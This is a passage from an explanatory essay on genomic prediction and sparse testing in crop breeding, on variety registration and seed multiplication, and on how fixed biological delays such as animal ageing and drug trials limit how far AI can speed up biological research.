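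Sparse testing goes further by growing each line at only some of the sites. A model predicts the line's results at the other sites from its results where it was grown and from its relatives' results. *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments in agronomy* (2026) describes it as thinning trials until the average line has less than one plot per site.

Jarquin and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when predictions replace some field tests. Testing all 843 hybrids in their larger set at three sites would have taken 2,529 plots. They used only a third of the results and predicted the rest. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured yields, averaged over the three sites.

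| What the breeders plant and what the model uses | 843 hybrids | 453 hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Different hybrids at each site, no DNA data | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Different hybrids at each site, DNA data | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Different hybrids at each site, DNA effects that vary by site | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Almost the same hybrids at every site, DNA effects that vary by site | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| As in the third row, with about half as many plots | 0.30 | 0.53 |

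Letting DNA effects vary by site improved the predictions more than any change in the planting plan. Halving the number of plots again reduced accuracy by about a tenth in the larger set and not at all in the smaller one. Other tests also show that breeders can use far fewer plots. *Optimizing Sparse Testing for Genomic Prediction of Plant Breeding Crops* reports that accuracy barely fell across four datasets when the model trained on 15% of the data.

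But even if accuracy barely falls, it may have been low to begin with. If the Kenyan trial records had a heritability of 0.5, a trial would rank hybrids at its own site with an accuracy of 0.71, while predictions that had a correlation of 0.34 with those records would have an accuracy of 0.48. Sparse testing is therefore worse than full testing of the same lines, but it makes sense when breeders use the saved plots to test more lines or more sites.

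Atanda and colleagues considered using sparse testing to save CIMMYT's wheat breeders a year. The breeders now test about 1,260 lines in one fully irrigated environment, then grow the best 280 in all six test environments the following year. Sparse testing would let them put new lines straight into the six environments. In a trial run on 280 lines, predictions for five of the environments were 42–111% better when half the lines grew in all six than when each line grew in only one. In the sixth, predictions improved nearly tenfold from a very low start.

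Part of those gains came from having three and a half times as much data. With each line in one environment, the breeders would fill 280 of the 1,680 combinations of line and environment. With half the lines grown everywhere, they would fill about 990. Jarquin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the number of plots constant, and they found a much smaller benefit from repeating the same hybrids at every site.

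### What companies say their models can do

Syngenta says that breeders once had to plant a hybrid and wait to learn how it would do in a new region, "but not anymore". Its *How AI is helping predict hybrid corn performance before planting* (2026) describes Pyrgos, a deep-learning model trained on more than a decade of the company's maize trials, covering more than a million hybrids, and on weather and soil data from the trial sites. One use of the model is to judge whether a hybrid bred in Brazil would suit Thailand.

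This is far more data than public researchers have. Entrants in the second round of the maize contest described earlier received data from about 180,000 plots. A model trained on tens of millions of data points might well predict interactions that models trained on less data miss.

Syngenta says the forecasts have "unprecedented accuracy" but gives no figure. To judge that claim, outsiders would need to know how well the model ranks new hybrids within a trial, how well it predicts yields in seasons outside its training data, and how much it improves on a linear model trained on the same records. The ranking matters because a model can predict yields well without distinguishing between hybrids, as the contest runner-up's did. The hybrid in the Brazilian example already exists and probably has trial records at home, which makes its yield easier to predict than that of an untested hybrid.

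*Data science at Monsanto* (INFORMS, 2018), an account from inside the company, says Monsanto used 15 years of maize records to move early testing from the field to the laboratory. The company could then evaluate about five times as many varieties without planting them, and bring products to market a year sooner. It read about 1,000 markers per seed and inferred another 50,000 from the seed's relatives.

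If Monsanto kept 20 lines, choosing them from 5,000 candidates instead of 1,000 would raise selection intensity by 22%, from 2.42 to 2.96. Predictions could then be 18% less accurate than first-year plots and still give the same gain, a year earlier, so the claim is plausible even for a mediocre model. But the article gives no accuracy and does not compare the later performance of lines chosen in the laboratory with that of lines chosen in the field. Bayer's *The Science Behind the Seed* says the company has begun deploying hybrids chosen with AI, which can analyse in minutes data that would take a person days or weeks. Faster analysis does not shorten the growing season needed to produce the data.

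RAGT also reports saving a year with its wheat variety RGT Gravity. The company's model agreed with results from two very different seasons, which gave the breeders enough confidence to multiply seed early. The model let the company take a commercial risk sooner, much as dairy companies do with young bulls, but it did not replace a trial.

A one-year saving is modest but not trivial. Most plant breeding programmes have four yearly testing stages before official evaluation, according to *The design of selection experiments using a model-based approach* (2026), so removing one would cut that period by a quarter. Removing more would mean releasing varieties after fewer seasons of testing.

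Companies that sell simulated trials claim less than Syngenta's headline suggests. Their simulations predict how each line would perform across many sites, years and kinds of weather, so breeders can drop weak candidates before planting. According to Seed World's *AI, Simulation, and the New Reality of Predictive Plant Breeding*, which promotes an interview with the head of the simulation company NoMaze, the result "isn't fewer field trials, but smarter ones".

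### Fewer trials now, worse predictions later

Each plot that breeders remove also leaves them with one fewer training record. At a heritability of 0.3 and with 1,000 independent genome segments, cutting the records from 2,000 to 1,000 lowers the accuracy given by the earlier formula from 0.61 to 0.48. Yearly gain would then fall by about a fifth unless the programme shortened its cycle or chose among more candidates.

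Old records can make up for only part of this. When Atanda and colleagues added an earlier year's wheat trials to the training data, their predictions did not consistently improve, although the lines came from the same breeding programme. They suspect the older lines were too distantly related to the new ones. The environments matter too, because a record from a fully irrigated plot is little help in predicting yield under drought.

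If a programme tests only the lines its model ranks highly, it gets no field data on the lines the model wrongly rejects, so those mistakes go uncorrected. Breeders can guard against this by planting a random sample of rejected lines each year, but the sample takes up some of the plots they had saved.

In Seed World's *Can Genomics Speed Up the Journey From Breeder to Farmer?*, Yue Yu, who studies plant genomics at the University of British Columbia, calls field testing the "gold standard" for checking predictions. Yu can imagine models good enough to make trials unnecessary, but not within our lifetime. That forecast is a guess about replacing all trials, and breeders could drop many more of them without reaching that point.

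### Official tests

British wheat breeders must put each new variety through two official tests. One checks that the variety is distinct from existing ones, uniform, and stable across generations. The other, called value for cultivation and use, compares its yield, quality and disease resistance with those of listed varieties. According to *Cereals National Listing*, from Scotland's official seed-testing body, SASA, the variety must show "a clear improvement" overall, although strength in one trait can make up for weakness in another.

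Better yield predictions would not shorten this stage under the present rules. The Animal and Plant Health Agency's *VCU protocols and procedures for testing agricultural crops* (2015, updated September 2026) says the value trials normally take at least two years. *DUS protocols for testing plant varieties* says the distinctness tests also usually take two years, or two growing cycles, and up to four years for grasses. The trials and tests run at the same time, so even if regulators accepted a predicted yield in place of a value trial, the variety would still have to wait for the distinctness tests. Vegetable varieties need only the distinctness tests.

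Even if regulators changed the rules, for example by accepting DNA evidence that a variety is distinct and uniform, farmers would still want to know how it performs. *How a vast data set guides variety recommendations* (Gosling, 2025) explains that AHDB's wheat committee draws on more than 80 yield trials for each candidate, including 31 sites harvested in 2025 and the earlier official trials. The committee also weighs disease resistance, grain quality and other traits, and a high-yielding candidate can fail on one serious weakness. Hector had the highest yield of the 12 wheats in AHDB's table but was not added to its recommended list.

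The Recommended List trials for all cereals and oilseeds cost £23.4 million over the five years to March 2026. Sparse testing might make them cheaper, but it could not show how varieties perform in another season's weather, as the extra year of trials does.

### Seed production and farmers' choices

A breeder starts with a few kilograms of a new line and has to multiply it. A farmer who sows 180 kg of wheat per hectare and harvests nine tonnes gets back 50 times the seed sown. At that rate, ten kilograms become 500 kg after one harvest, 25 tonnes after two and 1,250 tonnes after three, enough to sow about 7,000 hectares. Genomic prediction cannot raise this rate, but breeders can use it to choose which lines to start multiplying before the trials are over. A mistake costs little, because the breeder can sell surplus wheat seed as grain if it hasn't been chemically treated.

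Farmers then take years to switch to new varieties. The wheat Skyfall won a British award for outstanding varieties in 2015. In 2019, RAGT's senior breeder still described it as possibly the country's number one wheat, while showing a reporter its improved descendants. Some farmers replant their own grain instead of buying new seed. In the mid-2010s, royalties on this farm-saved seed made up about £10 million of the £35 million that British breeders collected. AHDB says it usually drops a cereal variety from its trials only when the variety's share of certified seed production falls below 2%.

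Farmers have good reasons to be slow to switch varieties. Skyfall is a bread wheat, so replacing it with a higher-yielding variety that millers reject could earn them less. A new variety has also been grown for fewer seasons, so its performance is less certain, and a breeder who skips trials passes some of that risk on to the farmer.

Farmers who always adopt new varieties late still benefit from faster breeding, but the benefit reaches them later, as it does for commercial dairy herds that lag behind elite ones. Yu argues that if technology cuts years from breeding and nothing else changes, the bottleneck may move to registration and release.

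## What does the breeding record imply for AI in the rest of biology?

AI should speed up biology a lot where researchers are waiting for an answer, and much less where they are waiting for an organism to grow, age or respond to treatment. Dairy breeders were mostly waiting for answers, and DNA tests removed nearly all of that wait. The balance between these two kinds of waiting varies across biology, so some fields could speed up far more than cattle breeding did and others far less.

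### The arithmetic of a fixed delay

Any project contains some time that better tools can shorten and some that they can't:

total time = (compressible time ÷ speed-up) + fixed time

However much the rest of a project speeds up, its total time never falls below the fixed part, so the maximum speed-up is the original length divided by the fixed part. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the fixed part is less than a tenth of the original length. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Blekhman applies it to research.

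In the earlier example of a progeny-tested bull, 4.5 of the 7 years were spent waiting for information. The other 2.5 years are held fixed in the table.

| How much sooner the information arrives | Generation interval | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.0 years | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 4.75 years | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 2.95 years | 2.4 |
| At once | 2.5 years | 2.8 |

Even perfect prediction would speed up this path by at most 2.8 times if the fixed part takes 2.5 years. That figure included some slack, and Holstein breeders have since reached 2.2 years. At the usual minimum of 21 months, the limit would be 4 times. Estimates of the maximum speed-up are therefore only as accurate as the estimate of the fixed part, and people tend to discover how much slack that part contains only after removing the other delays.

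### A three-year project in under four months

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to medical research in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divide a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. They count running the experiments as physical work and the other eight as cognitive.

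They searched studies from the five years up to March 2025 and found 20 speed-up estimates in 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or very high (above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones). They assumed a factor of 2 for what current AI could do as it spreads and, for a much more capable future AI, 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work.

The high figures come from tasks that suit machines. One AI system writes an encyclopaedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors need 10 to 40 hours. A robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in 8 days, about 40 times faster than a person who needs half a day for each. Much of its speed came from handling 16 samples at once. Hebenstreit and colleagues accept that studies with impressive results are more likely to be published, and that a faster task doesn't always mean a shorter project.

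Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments, including 3 months of biological waiting that nobody can shorten. The table gives the time in months.

| Speed of AI | Cognitive work | Other laboratory work | Fixed | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 | 1 |
| 2 times for both | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 times for cognitive work only | 0.24 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
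| 100 times for cognitive work, 2 for laboratory work | 0.24 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| 100 times for cognitive work, 25 for laboratory work | 0.24 | 0.36 | 3 | 3.6 | 10 |

The tenfold result depends heavily on only 3 of the 12 laboratory months being fixed. Those 3 months make up 8% of the project, while the fixed part of the bull's interval made up 36%. If 6 laboratory months were fixed, the same AI would finish the project in 6.5 months, a speed-up of 5.6. If all 12 were fixed, the speed-up would be only 2.9. Three months is enough for many experiments on cells and for a short study in mice, but not for a study of ageing.

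The factor of 100 is also doubtful for some tasks that Hebenstreit and colleagues class as cognitive. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and one study found that peer review takes 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. Nearly all of that time is spent waiting for busy people. An AI that reads a manuscript in a minute would save that time only if journals let it replace some reviewers.

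Hebenstreit and colleagues then asked eight biomedical researchers, who had all led projects published in leading journals, whether these speed-up factors were plausible for their own work. All seven who answered about experiment design thought a factor of 100 was too high, as did seven of the eight for generating hypotheses. Seven of the eight also thought a factor of 25 was too high for running experiments. They were more open to large speed-ups in paperwork, with four of seven finding the factor plausible for ethics approval and four of eight for writing the manuscript. All eight expected the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

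Eight people are too few to settle the question, but they gave concrete reasons. One had to take blood from 200 volunteers, and another had to measure an effect three months after a treatment. Their doubts about hypotheses look weaker now. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz at Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Neither of the two drugs he picked worked in human liver cells, while two of the three picked by the company's Co-Scientist system did. A test of five drugs is very small, and the cells took as long to respond to the AI's choices as to his.

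### What each science waits for

| Kind of research | What a result waits for | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A check of the proof | Short, if a computer can do it |
| Protein design and cell-free chemistry | Reactions, robots and deliveries | A day to a few weeks |
| Experiments on mice | The animals' response | Weeks, or years if the mice have to age |
| Drug trials | Patients to join and respond | Years |

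Mathematics has almost no fixed part, and AI has advanced fastest there. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that the user djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof without human judgement. People still need time to understand the results, and Thang Luong, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces proofs faster than mathematicians can read them.

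Some biology comes fairly close to this. OpenAI's GPT-5 model worked through 36,000 cell-free experiments with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. A cell-free reaction makes protein from the contents of broken cells, so nobody has to wait for living cells to grow, and a robot can prepare thousands of reactions side by side.

Designing proteins that stick to a chosen target is another example. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (2026) reports that Claude found such proteins for 14 of 15 targets, and that 22–35% of its designs worked, compared with a usual 10–15%. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory must test 23 designs if one in eight works, but 11 if one in four works. The higher success rate roughly halves the number of designs to test, but a laboratory tests them all at the same time, so it mainly saves money. Malina's *The Magic of Fast Feedback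 Loops* (2025) mentions a company that guarantees results for such tests in three weeks.

Animal experiments are slower. Malina, a machine-learning engineer at a gene-therapy company, estimates that one cheap round of drug experiments in mice takes at least two to four weeks. Blekhman adds that some mouse models of disease give no meaningful result until the animals have aged. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), the Stanford data scientist James Zou says that laboratories can mostly automate only some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

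Drug trials have the largest fixed part. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite the company's figure of 18 months to get from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical work, compared with the usual time of at least five or six years. In September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

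*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a newly proposed drug can face a decade of staged testing. If discovery shrinks from 5.5 years to 1.5 and testing still takes 10, the total falls from 15.5 years to 11.5. Making discovery nearly four times as fast would therefore get the drug to patients only 1.35 times as fast.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also note that a limited number of volunteers are available for trials. AI may make the shortage worse. If it designs more precisely targeted drugs, each will suit fewer patients, so its trials will take longer to fill. The team expects progress to be "highly jagged", with faster advances in fields where computers can check the results.

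Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions from August and September. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic estimates that if AI did all the non-physical work on the same budget, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields. It would rise three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. With current AI and widespread adoption, the estimates are about twofold for computing and 1.4-fold for chemistry.

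If the 40% were fixed, the formula would allow a speed-up of at most 2.5 times. Anthropic's estimate is higher, presumably because it models output instead of time and assumes that extra analysis can make up for some of the experiments. But physical work doesn't always take a fixed amount of time. A robot can take over the pipetting, for example, which would raise the limit. Time sheets also understate delays such as waiting for a mouse to age, because they count only the hours researchers work.

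### A growing queue of untested ideas

If AI speeds up thinking but not testing, untested ideas should accumulate, and there are signs that this has begun. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that about 44% had seen their main bottleneck move to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

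These answers come from online panels that may include too many frequent users of AI. The scientists also described what had changed without any comparison group, so a cut in a laboratory's budget could have lengthened some of the queues. A quarter of the scientists reported shorter queues, probably because AI helped them discard bad ideas or analyse results sooner.

A longer queue of ideas can help a laboratory, because it can select among them more strictly, as breeders do with calves. If a laboratory can test 10 ideas, having 100 to choose from instead of 50 lets it test the top 10% instead of the top 20%, which raises selection intensity by about 25%. The benefit is proportional to how accurately the laboratory ranks its ideas, so it gains nothing if it can't tell which are better.

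Checking AI output also uses up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. A scientist can check a proof against formal rules, but to know whether an AI was right about what a protein does, they have to make the protein and test it in a living system.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of the academic ChatGPT users they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because they finish tasks faster. In the paper, which was written largely from inside OpenAI, they warn that speeding up some tasks may have little effect on overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

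### Is breeding a fair comparison?

Several differences between breeding and the rest of biology suggest that the comparison is too pessimistic. One is that genomic prediction is a narrow tool. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes AI as a better way to search huge numbers of combinations, and genomic prediction fits that description well. But Amodei expects AI to design experiments and invent methods too, and new methods can shorten the part of the process that is otherwise fixed.

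Breeding offers some evidence on this, although people, not AI, developed the methods. Speed breeding has shortened generations of spring wheat severalfold, while the minimum generation time for cattle has barely fallen. Malina gives examples from the laboratory. One-step methods of joining pieces of DNA have replaced slower ones over the past 15 years, and AlphaFold has made it unnecessary to work out some protein structures by experiment. The objection is therefore a good one, because the fixed part sometimes shrinks a great deal. The record of genomic prediction provides little evidence of how often AI could make that happen.

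Breeding is also serial, while Amodei thinks researchers can pursue most major discoveries at once. With enough laboratories, animals and volunteers, a hundred independent three-year studies can all finish in three years. Ten studies that each depend on the last take 30 years regardless of the number of laboratories, whereas ten three-week tests in sequence take about seven months. The time needed therefore depends largely on how many steps must happen in sequence and how long each takes. Tomašev and colleagues note that many discoveries require a long series of smaller steps, each with its own test. Amodei is probably right about tools for measuring cells, which many groups can develop side by side, but less so about diseases of old age, where researchers must often see how one treatment turned out before they can design the next.

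The most important difference between breeding and medical research may be that a breeder needs a living calf at the end of each cycle, while a medical researcher often needs only knowledge and can look for a quicker test that gives the same answer. But the DNA test for bulls was also such a shortcut, and it worked because breeders already had the results of thousands of progeny tests. Finding an early sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood would likewise require samples from people who later fell ill. AI could find the sign quickly where researchers have stored such samples for decades, but elsewhere somebody would first have to spend years collecting them.

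Breeding may be instructive for other fields because prediction had nearly every advantage there, yet the speed-up was still limited. Dairy breeders had excellent data, a clear target in the form of a selection index, and strong commercial reasons to hurry. If prediction shortened generations only about threefold under those conditions, the gain might be smaller in a field with worse data and slower institutions.

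Each part of this argument fits only some of the breeding record. Holstein bulls are the only animals here whose breeders had excellent data and came close to the biological minimum generation time. Angus breeders had good predictions but kept using parents that were nearly five years old. Crop breeders were limited more by the accuracy of their predictions, and cheap field trials left them less to gain from prediction. For many biologists, poor data will limit AI long before the speed at which organisms grow and reproduce does.

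The clear target mattered too, because it let statisticians train a model and score it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, similarly depends on having a way to score answers to a problem written as code. Much of biology has no such score. For example, explanations of why neurons die in Alzheimer's disease are harder to rank than breeding bulls. Unlike a table of marker effects, AI systems that reason in words can work on such questions, but their users have more trouble telling whether the answer is right.

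Drug companies have at least as much reason to hurry as semen companies, but unlike semen companies, they can't sell a product based on a prediction. In that respect, medicine will probably speed up less than breeding did.

Drug development could speed up more in another respect. The formula counts only time, but progress also depends on how much each cycle achieves. About half of the doubling of gain in American Holsteins came from better choice of parents, even though progeny tests were already accurate for milk. Drug developers are far less accurate at choosing which candidates will succeed. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, which is close to the historical rate, a predictor that raised this to one in five would double the number of new drugs without shortening any trial. Building that predictor would need good data on why past drugs failed, and Hebenstreit and colleagues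 point out that researchers seldom publish negative results.

### Is the answer unknown, or must an organism live through it?

The breeding record suggests distinguishing delays in biology that exist because an answer is unknown from those that exist because an organism must live through them. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that researchers already had the correct answer and see which delays would remain.

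The two kinds of delay are easy to confuse because both can look like biological limits. Having to wait for a bull's daughters before judging him looked like one until breeders had a DNA test.

| Delay | Would knowing the answer remove it? | Could existing data supply the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A bull's daughters grow up and give milk | Yes | Yes, after decades of milk recording |
| A cow carries a calf | No | Does not apply |
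| A grafted pine shoot flowers | No | Does not apply |
| Mice grow old in a test of a drug against ageing | Yes | Only with an early sign that researchers trust |
| Patients take a drug in a Phase 3 trial | Mostly | Rarely well enough for regulators |
| A committee reviews a study | No | Does not apply |

Drug trials are a less obvious case of waiting for information. If everyone knew that rentosertib worked and was safe, nobody would need the trial, so most of its length is a wait to find out. AI could in principle remove that wait, but its predictions would have to be good enough for regulators to rely on when patients' lives are at risk. No collection of past trials yet provides the kind of evidence that the progeny-tested bulls gave breeders. A trial can therefore remain a fixed delay for years, even though biology doesn't require it.

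Delays from committees and queues are not biological, and knowing the answer doesn't remove them. Institutions can shorten them without AI, as the start-up Capable did for its 24-hour drug laboratory.

Biological waits also take up a larger share of a project's time as AI improves. In the project that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe, the fixed three-month wait grows from 8% of the total time to 83% once AI has sped up all the work it can. Doubling the AI's speed again would save about nine days, while cutting the biological wait from three months to two would save a month.
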